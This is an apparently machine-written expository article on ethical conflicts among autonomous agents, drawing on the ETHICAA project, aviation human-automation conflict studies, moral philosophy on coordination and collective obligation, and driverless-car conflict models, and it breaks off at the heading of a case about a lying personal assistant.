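# Ethical conflicts among interacting autonomous agents in open, decentralised systems

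## What is an ethical conflict between autonomous agents?

An ethical conflict between autonomous agents is a situation in which several agents, artificial or human, cannot all satisfy the ethical requirements that apply to them. For example, a program that guards a patient's medical records may be justified in refusing a request for them, while a program looking for a safe drug for the same patient is equally justified in making it. Both programs do what their designers rightly intended, but the patient loses either her privacy or her treatment. Two research fields study such conflicts. Multi-agent systems research concerns groups of programs and robots that act in a shared environment, and machine ethics concerns ways of building moral considerations into a machine's decisions.

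Much of the vocabulary below comes from ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), a project funded by the French national research agency. The project published its main reports between 2015 and 2018. Its partners were university laboratories in Paris and Caen, the Mines school at Saint-Étienne, the Institut Mines-Télécom, the aerospace research centre ONERA and a knowledge-engineering company, Ardans. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) gives the project's aim as defining what an autonomous entity able to manage ethical conflicts should be. The team started from constructed cases and used them to identify features of systems and decisions that make ethical conflict likely. The project's closing white paper, *Éthique et agents autonomes* (ETHICAA, 2018), cautions that a value in a program is a simplified piece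 of knowledge in computable form and does not make the machine moral. Saying that an agent "has" a moral rule is therefore shorthand for saying that somebody represented the rule in it.

### Agents and the people around them

An artificial agent is a program or robot that perceives part of its surroundings, chooses actions to pursue goals and can communicate with others. Belloni and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who deal with such agents. A human operator is a professional who supervises or directs one or more agents, as a drone pilot does. A human user uses an agent's functions without knowing how they work. This report adds the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

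Different people often hold these roles. If a robot carries blood samples around a hospital, the hospital is its principal, the technician who supervises it is its operator, and the nurse who sends it off is its user. A visitor who steps out of its way in the corridor has none of these roles. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) calls such people "unconscious users", who do not know that they are interacting with an artificial agent and have no way to give it their preferences. The standard example is a pedestrian who meets a driverless car.

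Automated and autonomous machines can both run without a human at the controls, but automation replaces a routine manual process with a fixed sequence of steps, while autonomy involves adapting to circumstances. A washing machine performs the same actions in the same order for a given input, whereas a scouting robot has to adjust to unmapped ground. Boissier and colleagues give a subtler example from spaceflight. A function that computes a satellite's orientation whenever star data arrive, and issues an error message if it fails, is automated. Software that monitors the spacecraft's condition, detects a decline and takes corrective action without the ground station is autonomous.

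Autonomy is also relative to a task and to another party. The roadmap reports a definition under which an agent is autonomous with respect to another, for a given function, if the other does not dictate how it behaves in that function. A car can be autonomous in its steering but not in its choice of destination. ETHICAA describes applying the word to machines as a misuse of language, because machines show no will of their own that could escape their users' control. The weaker, task-relative sense is enough for studying conflict, because what matters there is that no person reconciles the machine's choice with everyone else's at the moment it acts.

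### Open, decentralised and heterogeneous systems

An open system is one that agents with different makers and owners can enter and leave while it runs. In an online marketplace, for example, sellers add and remove pricing programs, so a program that its owner tuned against last month's rivals faces new ones today. Boissier and colleagues also count changing situations as part of openness, so an agent in such a market has to cope with a sudden shortage of goods as well as with unfamiliar agents.

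In a decentralised system, no central controller makes or reconciles the agents' decisions. On a two-lane road, for example, each driver, or each car's software, decides alone whether to overtake. An open system need not be decentralised. Aircraft with many different owners come and go at an airport, but a controller in the tower sets their order.

Heterogeneity means that the agents differ in how they are built, how they decide or what they value. For example, three friends arranging a lunch can form a heterogeneous system if one answers her messages herself, another uses an assistant program that never reveals his other appointments, and the third uses a rival product that shares her whole calendar to save time. Boissier and colleagues regard heterogeneity as inherent in openness, since a system that outsiders can join will receive agents of different kinds. They also expect an open organisation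 to keep some influence over its members through rules that give them reason to avoid undesirable behaviour. Openness is therefore a matter of degree, and the organisation's rules can conflict with what a member's principal wants.

### Moral rules, ethical principles and dilemmas

Agents in such a system may disagree about what is good, or agree about that but still disagree about what to do. A moral rule states that an action or value is good or bad in a given situation. An ethical principle is a procedure for choosing the right action when moral rules, desires and abilities conflict. Ordinary English does not distinguish "moral" from "ethical" in this way. ETHICAA acknowledges that the two words originally meant the same thing, but the project followed a later French usage.

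Its formal work defines a moral rule as a set of correct states for each of several situations, and an ethical principle as a rule that sets priorities among the moral rules. These priorities can vary by situation. An agent can comply with its ethical principle throughout and still break some moral rules.

A lecture by a member of the project, Bonnet (2023), in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, gives short examples of moral rules and ethical principles. One moral rule is "Giving something to a poor agent is moral". One ethical principle approves an action that is possible, desirable and moral under at least one moral rule. Another, on its natural reading, approves an action that no moral rule makes immoral. Suppose an agent also has a rule against breaking promises, and could feed a poor neighbour only with money that it had promised to a third party. If the agent desires to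 help, the first principle approves the gift and the second does not. Two agents with identical moral rules can therefore judge the same action differently because their principles differ, and a designer who compared only their rules would not predict the disagreement.

An ethical dilemma is a choice in which every option open to an agent violates something the agent has moral reason to respect. Boissier and colleagues cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who could join the Free French forces in exile or stay with his mother and help her to live. The outcome affects other people, but he alone makes the choice. ETHICAA defines an option as unsatisfactory if at least one of its consequences is bad or if the act is bad in itself, as a lie may be even when all its effects are good. The agent faces a dilemma if every option is unsatisfactory. The result depends on which consequences the agent can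 perceive and how it appraises them, so the same situation may be a dilemma for one agent and an easy choice for another.

Agents can conflict even when none of them faces a dilemma. The program that guards the patient's records has a rule to refuse strangers, and the prescribing program has a rule to check for allergies before prescribing. Each program has a clear course of action on its own. The conflict arises only when the prescribing program, a stranger to the first, asks for the records, so an inspector who examined each program separately would find no fault in either.

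### Where a conflict arises and what form it takes

Belloni and colleagues list four places where ethical conflict can arise:

- within an agent, as when its ethical rules are inconsistent;
- between an agent and the ethical principles of the system it belongs to, as when the good of its principal competes with the common welfare, the good of everyone whom the decision affects;
- between an agent and a human operator or user who disagree about a decision that raises ethical issues, where much depends on who has authority, the power to control a resource, task or decision against another's wishes;
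- among several agents, including humans, as when people's goals collide.

One incident can involve conflicts in more than one of these places. If an operator orders the hospital robot through a ward at night, its rule to obey may clash with its rule to let patients sleep, and the order may also violate the ward's own code. The list does not quite fit the definition given four months later in the project's roadmap, which requires "several autonomous agents" and so seems to exclude a conflict within one agent. Both cases are covered if an ethical conflict is defined more broadly as a situation in which an agent, or several agents or people, cannot meet all the ethical requirements on them. A dilemma is then an ethical conflict with a single agent.

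Research on aircraft automation offers a scheme for describing what sets the parties to a conflict at odds. Pizziol's doctoral thesis, *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* (2013), traces conflicts between people and machines to two facts: both can decide and act, and their actions may be inconsistent. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais define a conflict as the execution of actions that are incoherent at the level of the whole system, meaning that one action tends to bring the system to one state and another to a different state. Each action may still fit the plan of the agent that performs it. They describe three forms of conflict, using an aircraft as the example.

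In a logical conflict, the agents' goals contradict each other. For example, two agents control the altitude of one aircraft. Both know that it is at 4,000 feet, but one wants it at 6,000 feet and the other wants it at 2,000, so one commands a climb and the other a descent.

In a knowledge conflict, the agents share a goal but have different information. Suppose both want to fly at 5,000 feet, but one estimates the present altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000. One commands a descent and the other a climb, so an observer who saw only the controls could not distinguish this from a logical conflict. A reliable altimeter would distinguish them, because the knowledge conflict ends once both agents accept its reading, while the logical conflict between agents that want 6,000 and 2,000 feet remains.

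In a resource conflict, which Pizziol and colleagues call physical, one agent could still control the aircraft's altitude while another now controls its turn. The engines may lack the thrust for both the climb rate that one agent needs and the turn rate that the other needs. The goals are compatible in themselves, and stronger engines would let both agents succeed.

Where a conflict arises is independent of the form it takes. For example, two hospitals' programs can conflict because they have different information, and so can an operator and a drone. The cases in this table are invented.

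| Place | Logical | Knowledge | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an agent | A companion robot must tell the truth and keep its user's secret, and a relative asks about it | A car's camera reports a child on the road; its radar reports nothing | A care robot has battery charge for only one of two urgent duties |
| Agent and system's principles | A seller's program has orders to hide a defect that the marketplace's code says sellers must disclose | A file-sharing program lists a film as free to copy; the network's register lists it as protected | A file-sharing program keeps all its bandwidth for its own user, against the network's rule of sharing |
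| Agent and operator or user | A patient asks a monitoring program to hide a lapse that it has the task of reporting | An operator believes a building is empty; the drone's software detects people inside | An operator and a rescue drone's planner assign its only lifebuoy to different swimmers |
| Several agents, including humans | Two relatives' assistant programs press a hospital for opposite treatments | Two dispatch programs hold different reports of which casualty is in more danger | Two hospitals' programs claim the last free ventilator |

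The upper two rows extend the aviation scheme beyond its original scope, which is agents that act on a common system. Inside one agent, the conflicting parties are rules or sensors, and a system's principles are a standard that does not act. The columns can also overlap in practice. Better information would seem to settle the case of the drone and the building, but the operator and the software's designers may still have different values about how certain anyone should be before an attack.

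### When a clash of goals becomes an ethical matter

The altitude example becomes an ethical conflict only when its outcome could wrong or harm somebody. Boissier and colleagues observe that an agent interacting only with artefacts cannot raise an ethical issue, unless the artefacts are related to another agent. If the two altitude controllers run in a desktop simulation, the contradiction between 2,000 and 6,000 feet is a fault for an engineer to repair. In an airliner with other traffic at 6,000 feet, the same contradiction affects several hundred people's claim not to be put in danger.

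Pizziol and colleagues count incoherent actions as a conflict only if they matter for the mission, for safety or the like. This criterion admits cases with hardly any ethical content. In July 2011 ONERA was testing an unmanned helicopter, Ressac, on a route through three waypoints. Rain began, and the safety pilot took manual control to land it. In doing so he happened to fly over the first waypoint, so the software moved on to the second phase of its plan. When the rain stopped and the team restored automatic flight, the helicopter headed for the second waypoint, but the operators expected it to resume the first leg. None of the team understood its behaviour, and they began to panic. This was a knowledge conflict under Pizziol and colleagues' definition, but it was not an ethical conflict unless the helicopter endangered someone.

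An ethical conflict is a clash in which someone's claims or welfare are at stake. The roadmap's definition is narrower, requiring that the agents be able to deprive at least one human being of privacy or dignity. Read literally, that leaves out death and injury, which some of the project's own cases involve. Neither definition requires the person to be present. Two programs that bargain over the last ventilator have an ethical conflict even if no human reads their exchange, because the outcome will affect a patient. Wronging someone is not enough by itself, since the agents must also be in conflict. Two pricing programs that settle on an inflated price may wrong every customer, but they are not in conflict with each other.

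### Whether the agents must know of the conflict

Definitions of conflict differ in a way that matters for ethics. Cristiano Castelfranchi, as summarised by Boissier and colleagues, holds that two agents are in conflict if they have at least two contradictory goals, are aware of the contradiction, and have to make a choice. Differences of knowledge and competition for resources do not obviously fit this definition, so he adds goals to make them fit. For differences of knowledge, he adds the goal that all agents should have coherent beliefs. For competition over a resource, he gives one agent the goal that the other should fail to achieve its own. This makes every conflict a contradiction between goals, but it attributes to agents some goals that they may never have had. For example, an agent that needs a ventilator for its patient does not necessarily want another patient to go without one.

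Under Markus Hannebauer's definition, also in the roadmap, a conflict exists whenever one agent's requirements, including its needs for resources, are incompatible with those of other agents. This definition does not include the condition of awareness.

Frédéric Dehais and Philippe Pasquier give a more general definition. They describe a situation by propositions that express the agents' goals and beliefs, the resources and the physical constraints. Some of these propositions are "crucial", meaning that they state what must hold, for example that a given resource is not shareable or that the agents' goals must be consistent. There is a conflict if the other propositions the agents hold, taken together, make at least one crucial proposition false. In an ethical case, a crucial proposition might be that no record leaves the hospital without the patient's consent. If one program has the goal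 of sending the record out and another has the information that the patient refused, the two together violate the proposition, even though neither program has all the information. Boissier and colleagues call this generality both the strength and the limit of the definition, because someone has to model every conflicting situation. If nobody listed a person's claim as crucial, there would be no conflict under this definition, however badly the agents treated that person.

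An experiment gives a strong reason not to make awareness a condition of conflict. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, designed an autopilot based on several real ones and searched its logic for mode changes that a pilot might miss. They found three. In one, a level aircraft close to its maximum speed automatically starts to climb at 1,000 feet a minute. They then tested ten general aviation pilots in a simulated flight that included all three changes. Eight did not notice the first conflict, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. All ten noticed the other two, but three pilots mishandled the second, and only one reported understanding what the autopilot had done in the third.

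On Castelfranchi's definition, those eight pilots were not in conflict with the autopilot. Yet the danger to the other aircraft existed whether or not the pilots knew about it, and their ignorance made it harder to avert. The experiment shows that a person can be party to a serious clash without noticing it. It used only ten volunteers in a simulator, with an autopilot built for the purpose, so it cannot show how often this happens in service, but the argument does not depend on the frequency.

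The method the researchers used to find the three conflicts also suggests that agents can be in conflict without knowing it. They modelled the pilot and autopilot together as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the current states and a step can occur only when the right states have tokens. If the autopilot changes mode and the pilot does not notice, their tokens are in different states, and a later step that needs both in the same state can never occur. An analyst can find that blocked step from the diagram alone, before any pilot flies. Awareness still affects what happens next, because agents that know of a conflict can negotiate, give way or be held responsible for refusing to, but if none of them knows, someone else has to find the conflict first.

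## Why can agents that each decide rightly go wrong together?

The pilots in the simulator got into trouble because they missed what the autopilot was doing, but agents can also produce a bad result together when each of them misses nothing and decides correctly. Philosophers have described how this happens to agents that share an aim but fail to coordinate, and to agents that owe duties to different people. Logicians have studied agents that belong to several groups or follow several moral codes, and computer scientists have studied agents that hold different beliefs. In each case, an example with two agents who have two options each is enough to show what causes the problem and what would remove it.

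### A shared aim without coordination

Suppose two rescue robots reach a collapsed building and cannot contact each other. They can lift a beam that has trapped ten people or prop up a ceiling over six others. Each job takes both robots, so if they split up they save nobody. Both follow the act-utilitarian principle, under which an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences in the circumstances.

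Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, used a case with the same numbers to find a gap in that principle. His two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other. The table gives the value of each overall outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, which produces an outcome worth 6 units. If Whiff alone had pushed, the outcome would have been worth 0, so Whiff acted rightly given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. Both complied fully with act-utilitarianism, yet the outcome was four units short of the best one. They would also have complied if both had pushed. Regan calls act-utilitarianism "indeterminate" for this reason. He argues that universal compliance is always compatible with the best outcome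 but does not guarantee it.

Strictly, this is not an ethical conflict, because Whiff and Poof could both meet all their requirements by pushing their buttons. This is partly why some philosophers have thought there is no real problem. J. L. Mackie, discussing a similar case, held that rational agents of good will who know the facts, and know this about each other, will choose the actions that lead to the best outcome. Regan grants that pushing is in some sense the obvious choice, but denies that the act-utilitarian principle makes it so, because if Poof does not push, for whatever reason, the principle requires Whiff not to push either.

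A related reply appeals to symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so the principle must require the same act of both, and the best shared act is to push. Regan answers by changing the payoffs to 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Agents who had to act alike would both push and get 3, although they could have had 4 by acting differently. Two robots running the same software, for which the symmetry argument is tempting, would do badly in this second case unless something, such as a serial number, made them behave differently.

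Crediting each agent with an equal share of what the group achieves, an approach Regan attributes to Peter Singer among others, does not help either. Regan imagines 100 agents, any 60 of whom can produce a joint benefit, while an agent that stays out produces 1 unit by itself. If the benefit is worth 110 units and 99 agents have joined, the last one's share would be 1.1, so it joins, adds nothing and forgoes its own unit. If the benefit is worth 50 units and 59 agents have joined, the next one's share would be about 0.83, so it stays out and nobody gets the 50. Whiff and Poof would also remain stuck, since half of 6 is still more than half of 0.

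Under Regan's remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent finds out which others are willing and able to co-operate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. If Poof will not co-operate and will not push, Whiff should not push either, which yields 6. Regan offers a proof that no theory of the form "do the act that..." can guarantee that the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, get the best result open to them as a group. He argues that his theory can, because it also governs how the agents choose. Hayward similarly argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that agents who frame their options collectively can reach better outcomes than strict act-utilitarians.

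The economist Roy Harrod had suggested a similar remedy, which Jonathan Harrison dismissed as either circular or self-contradictory. The worry is that whether Whiff should co-operate depends on whether Poof is a co-operator, which seems to depend in turn on Whiff. Regan thinks Harrison was wrong, but his answer takes two difficult chapters and an appendix.

The two robots could coordinate with much less, such as the single message "I am going to the beam". The sender has no reason to lie, and a receiver that believes the message has no reason to go elsewhere. A convention that robots always start with the largest group of survivors would also work. But a decentralised system has no dispatcher to send the message or set the convention. In an open system, the other robot's maker may use a different radio protocol or a different convention, such as starting with the nearest survivors. Openness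 also weakens the first step of Regan's procedure, because a list of willing partners goes out of date whenever an agent arrives or leaves. Regan also excludes the consequences of running the procedure when he assesses his theory. He thinks this damages his case only slightly, but in a collapsed building, survivors may die during the minutes that robots spend identifying partners.

### Duties to different people

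Agents with exactly the same aim can at least avoid the prisoner's dilemma. In this dilemma, each agent does better by choosing one option whatever the other does, but if both choose it, both do worse than if neither had. Tilley (1999) points out that two fully informed players who care only about their combined payoff cannot face this dilemma. It requires them to disagree about who should make the sacrifice when only one does.

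Moral duties can bring that disagreement back. The ordinary view, which philosophers call common-sense morality, is that people have special obligations to their own children, friends or patients, so different people have different aims. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, asked whether people who successfully follow such a morality could thereby achieve its aims less well. His case concerns two parents, A and B, who cannot communicate. In the version given by Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, each can save either their own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. If the lesser harm counts as 1 and the greater as 2 (illustrative numbers), the harm to A's child and to B's child is as follows.

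| | B protects own child | B protects A's child |
|---|---|---|
| A protects own child | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A protects B's child | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A's child suffers one unit less if A protects her. The same is true for B and B's child, so both parents do their duty by protecting their own child, and each child suffers 2 units. If both had neglected that duty and protected the other's child, each child would have suffered 1. Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if, by all successfully following it, people achieve its aims less well than if none of them had.

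This kind of dilemma can arise without family ties. Hammerton discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie crave killing and will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that can prevent either one of their own killings or two of the other's. If each has a duty to kill as few people as possible, each must take their own drug, and four children die. If they treated each other, two would die. "Do not kill" is enough to produce the dilemma because it gives each agent an aim about its own conduct, even though it looks like the same rule for everyone.

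Parfit proposed revising common-sense morality only for cases of this kind. Ideally, everyone should act in the way that better achieves the aims of each, which means each parent should protect the other's child. When not everyone will do this, an agent should do its part if at least *k* agents will do theirs, where *k* is the smallest number whose co-operation serves the aims of each better than no co-operation at all. For the two parents, *k* is 2.

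This conditional rule runs into Regan's difficulty. If A will protect B's child, B must reciprocate. If neither will protect the other's child, both may keep protecting their own. The parents comply with the rule in both cases, much as Whiff and Poof complied in the outcomes worth 10 and 6. The revision therefore permits co-operation, and even requires it once it is under way, but something else has to start it.

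Hammerton also considers the objection that rules like Parfit's are ad hoc. One answer, which he takes from Parfit, is that they are not ad hoc because they correct a mistake moral theories make here, that of considering the effects of single acts but neglecting the effects of sets of acts. Frank Jackson has disputed that this is a mistake.

Defenders of common-sense morality doubt that it needs repair. Hammerton summarises several replies, including Arthur Kuflik's *A Defense of Common-Sense Morality* (1986), as arguing that this morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent self-defeat. He adds that Parfit made these critics a significant concession in *Comments* (1986). The duty to keep promises is an obvious candidate for such a rule. Parents who could talk might agree to protect each other's children, and ordinary morality would then require both to keep the agreement.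 This is a fair defence of common-sense morality as a whole, but it does not help two parents who cannot talk.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, also rejects Parfit's charge that common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". If a duty to one's child is an aim, which parents can achieve more or less well, the two parents have achieved it badly. But if it is simply something to do, both have done it, and the result, though unfortunate, does not count against their morality.

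A designer has to deal with the result under either view. If two programs take the parents' place, each with orders to protect its own hospital's patients, a message is no longer enough. A program that received a promise of help would still serve its own patients better by keeping its ambulance at home. The programs need commitment, an arrangement that either prevents them from breaking the promise or penalises them for it. In a decentralised system, nobody has the power to impose the penalty. In an open system, an agent can accept help and then leave, or return under another name, so even the threat of refusing it help next time may do little to deter it.

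### Several groups and several codes

The parents' case can also be described as a clash between what one parent ought to do and what the pair ought to do. *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (Kooi and Tamminga, 2008) presents a deontic logic (a logic of obligation) in which both groups and individuals have obligations. Its statements concern what one group ought to bring about in the interest of another, and each set of interests supplies a moral code. Two groups face a moral conflict if each has a moral obligation and they cannot fulfil both.

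In this logic, conflict is possible only when there is more than one group or more than one code. If a single group with a single code ought to open a valve and also ought to keep it shut, the two obligations combine into an obligation to do both. Since "ought" implies "can" in this logic, the group would have to be able to make the valve open and shut at once, which is impossible.

Parent A's case shows how a second code can be enough to create a conflict. In the interest of her own child, A ought to protect that child, because doing so spares the child one unit of harm whatever B does. In the interest of both children, she ought to protect B's child, because doing so reduces their total harm by one unit whatever B does. She cannot fulfil both obligations. Kooi and Tamminga illustrate such a conflict with the prisoner's dilemma, using codes for the interests of each prisoner and of the pair.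 A program that answers both to its own hospital and to a regional network could be in the same position.

In the model of Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, two groups with no member in common cannot have contradictory obligations under one code. The model assumes that the code classes every outcome as either good or bad. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever outsiders do, and better in at least one case. A group ought to bring something about if all its undominated actions guarantee it. If Angela ought to make an alarm sound and Bob ought to keep it silent, each must therefore be able to succeed whatever the other does. Both could then succeed at once, and the alarm would both sound and stay silent, which is impossible. The same argument works if Angela and Bob follow different codes.

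This result excludes some clashes that it seems to cover, such as the one between the two controllers with targets of 6,000 and 2,000 feet for the same aircraft. Neither can guarantee its target altitude while the other resists, so in this logic neither is obliged to reach it, and there is no moral conflict. The logic is more useful for finding agents that belong to two groups at once.

Tamminga and Hindriks give the example of a man drowning off the coast. Angela, an excellent swimmer, and Bob, a moderate one, can save him if they both swim. Charlotte swims badly, but she can operate a motor dinghy and save him with Bob's help. Bob cannot take part in both rescues. Angela and Bob have a collective obligation to swim, while Bob and Charlotte have a collective obligation not to swim. All three follow the same code and want the same thing. As a group of three they ought to save the man, but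 they have no obligation to do it by swimming and none to do it by boat.

With only Angela and Bob, the same authors show why a group's obligation does not reduce to the obligations of its members. The two will save the man if both swim or both take the dinghy, but he will drown if they split up. As a pair, they ought to do the same thing. But Angela's better option depends on what Bob does, so she has no individual obligation to swim or to take the dinghy. The same is true of Bob. If she swims and he takes the dinghy, the man drowns even though each has met all their individual obligations.

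To fill the gap, Tamminga and Hindriks introduce the "member obligation", a duty to do one's part in a plan that the group has adopted. Only a "closed" plan, one that includes every mixture of the parts it allows, ensures that the group succeeds when each member complies. "Either we both swim or we both take the dinghy" is not closed, because Angela can follow it by swimming while Bob follows it by taking the dinghy.

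An agent's obligations as a member of a group can also conflict with her obligations as an individual. Suppose Angela and Bob could each save a drowning man without the other's help, Angela by swimming and Bob by boat, and they plan for Bob to go while Angela stays ashore. She ought to stay as a member of the group, but as an individual she ought to swim, because that saves the man whatever Bob does. If she stays and Bob's engine fails, the man will die. Dietz (2021), in *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*, argues that a member may also have special reasons against taking part that the group does not share. The group then ought to act even though she ought not to help, and Dietz expects such cases to produce a troubling kind of rational conflict.

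A shared code would settle parent A's obligations, but Bob already shares one with Angela and Charlotte. He needs a single plan that covers all three of them. Both remedies are harder to obtain in open systems. Agents from different makers arrive with different codes, and a later section describes simulations of the effects. Newcomers also add groups that might need the same agent for different plans. Tamminga and Hindriks deliberately idealise by counting any set of individuals as a group, so three agents form seven groups, ten form 1,023, and each arrival roughly doubles the total. If the system is also decentralised, nobody has the authority to decide which plan an agent should follow.

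### Different beliefs

Regan's agents go wrong without being mistaken about the facts. Sobel (2010) notes in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* that Regan deals only with "fully objective" theories, under which an agent's possibly defective beliefs do not affect what it ought to do. A driverless car, however, has to choose based on its sensor data.

Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, model conflicts between two vehicles that may each have incomplete or contradictory evidence. They begin with agents that have complete information. Agents A and B are in conflict if three things are true:

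- A would achieve all its goals if B did what A asked;
- B would achieve all its goals if A did what B asked;
- they cannot achieve all these goals together.

The model then uses A's beliefs in place of the facts. A sorts its evidence into consistent sets, each of which describes worlds that A considers possible. It looks for a "winning strategy", a way of acting that achieves its goals in all of those worlds. To test for a conflict, A works out the most valuable set of goals it could achieve with B's help. A believes it is in a possible conflict if every way of achieving those goals fails in some world it considers possible because B pursues its own goals there instead.

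In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) restate the condition more simply. A conflict arises when agents, given their beliefs, cannot identify a dominant strategy, meaning one that outperforms all the alternatives in satisfying their goals. The two formulations are not quite equivalent, because a dominant strategy can still fail to achieve the goals, in which case it is not a winning strategy.

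In Damm and colleagues' main example, car A is heading towards an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane highway. Car B is approaching from behind in the left lane, far enough back that it might still brake. A's goal is to change lanes after B has passed if B stays fast, and in front of B otherwise. The table shows whether A achieves this goal.

| | B keeps its speed | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A changes lane in front of B | No | Yes |
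| A changes lane after B has passed | Yes | No |

Neither option succeeds in both columns, so A has no winning strategy. If A asks B whether it will brake and B replies that it will not, A can rule out the worlds in which B slows down, and waiting becomes a winning strategy. The difficulty arises from A's uncertainty combined with its unwillingness to drive slowly. If A were content to drive slowly, it could stay in its lane until B had passed, whatever B's speed.

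Some conflicts exist only in an agent's beliefs. Suppose car A's radar readings show that car B is fast, while readings from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, show that B is slow. B is in fact fast and will stay fast, so both cars would achieve their goals if A waited, but A cannot rule out a conflict until it knows which sensor to trust. Rakow and colleagues class a conflict as believed but not actual if a joint solution exists. They contrast this with the case of two vehicles that reach a narrowing in the road at the same time, both intending to go through without a collision. Better sensors would not resolve that conflict, because the road is too narrow for both vehicles and one has to yield.

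An actual conflict can also exist when neither the people in the car nor its software notice it. Rakow and colleagues describe a car with two goals, saving time and sparing cyclists discomfort. It overtakes cyclists closely and legally, but it cannot detect that they feel intimidated, so it has no reason to believe that its goals conflict. The car is in a similar position to the eight pilots who did not notice the autopilot's mode change. The designers could add sensors that recognise signs of discomfort, disable close overtaking, or relax the goal of saving time. Any one of these changes would remove the conflict, because the conflict depends on the combination of the car's beliefs, available actions and goals.

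When a conflict comes from what the agents believe, sharing information is the natural remedy. Damm and colleagues propose that vehicles first exchange their observations. If that does not resolve the conflict, they disclose their strategies, as B did when it said that it would not brake. If B refuses, A can disclose its goals and ask B to respect them. As a last resort, the two negotiate over which goals to give up, and the conflict is then no longer about beliefs. In the example Damm and colleagues give, both cars value avoiding a collision most. B also keeps its goal of driving fast, because it is in the fast lane, and A gives up changing lane immediately. This choice depends on weights that somebody has to assign to the goals, and the paper says these must reflect morality and law.

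Each step requires the vehicles to give up some privacy, and the early steps work only if the receiver accepts the information it is sent. In one version of the lane-change example, A accepts B's report of its own speed over A's own radar and lidar readings. That is reasonable if B is known to be reliable. On an open road, B may be unknown to A and have a faulty speedometer, a reason to exaggerate or no compatible radio, and a decentralised system has no trusted controller to confirm the report. Rakow and colleagues would let a vehicle resolve such conflicts alone only within limits fixed at design time.

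The model analyses only two agents at a single moment and treats all other traffic as part of the environment. It also leaves A's beliefs about B's beliefs for future work, although on a real road A may need to know whether B has seen the obstacle.

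## What do constructed case studies reveal about these conflicts?

ETHICAA's four invented cases, two about vehicles and two about personal information, leave uncertain what each agent knows and how good each outcome is, unlike examples with two agents and two options, which settle both in advance. Belloni and colleagues chose the cases to cover military and civilian uses, robots and software, physical acts and disclosures, and agents that decide alone or with others. They think none of these conflicts has a right solution, although an agent can sometimes delay its decision, delegate it, give up a goal or look for new information.

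### The responsible vehicle

A driverless car is travelling along a two-lane road, and several vehicles are approaching in the other lane. Suddenly another car speeds towards it. The driverless car's software can keep it in its lane and accept the collision, or change lanes and risk hitting the approaching traffic. No central controller directs the vehicles. The software normally obeys the highway code but may have to break it in an emergency, and it has to determine on its own whether this situation is an emergency.

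The car's passengers and the people in the other lane can all claim protection from a collision that they did nothing to cause. One natural approach is to multiply the probability of each possible accident by its severity and choose the lane with the lower total. Suppose that staying in the lane means a certain accident with a severity of 3, while changing lanes carries a 30% chance of an accident with a severity of 10 (invented numbers). Both options have an expected severity of 3, so the calculation does not settle the matter. Belloni and colleagues raise the possibility of such a tie and add that the software's model may be too incomplete to tell the two situations apart. For example, it may not include the number of people in each vehicle.

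The options still differ in who would be responsible for an accident. If the driverless car stays in its lane, the faulty car causes the accident. If it changes lanes, the people who use or operate it could be responsible for hitting someone who was driving correctly. An expected cost calculation leaves out this difference unless somebody decides how much weight to give responsibility.

In the project's roadmap, Boissier and colleagues added a harsher variant, in which a car on a bridge can avoid a pedestrian only by driving off the edge with its passenger. ETHICAA observes in its white paper that some people would decide by the number of lives, while others would want the car to save its driver whatever happens. It infers that nobody can establish universal ethical principles for this kind of case. The disagreement does mean that a manufacturer cannot count on public agreement, but it does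 not justify that inference, because some of the people who disagree may be mistaken.

### The conflicting unmanned aircraft

Belloni and colleagues introduce their second case as one about unethical orders, such as an order to fire on a mixed group of soldiers and civilians, but the case they work out is about where an unmanned aircraft should crash after a failure. It can reach only two sites, a small village and an outpost where the operator's relatives are. The operator can choose the site, let the software choose, or wait for the software's choice and then overrule it.

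The people at both sites have a claim not to be hit. The operator also has a personal reason to spare the outpost, but the software may have no information about that reason, and the villagers have no grounds to accept it. As with the car, the software may be unable to compare the two crashes properly.

*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) models this case as a Petri net, the type of diagram used in the autopilot study. Here some of the tokens stand for values, and a decision that betrays a value uses up its token. The operator and the software share the value "minimise civil casualties", but only the operator holds the value "spare relatives". In the paper's example run, the operator decides on the village, which betrays the shared value, and the software decides on the outpost. The software has authority at first, but the operator takes it back and the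 aircraft hits the village. The model leaves open who may transfer authority, a question that also arises with real aircraft.

The model gives a strange result if the operator and the software both do nothing. Neither then betrays any value, so this is the best outcome by token count, even though the failure will still bring the aircraft down somewhere. This happens because the net uses up tokens when an agent decides, not when the aircraft crashes. Boissier and colleagues mention attaching values to the crash itself as an alternative.

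### The lying personal assistant

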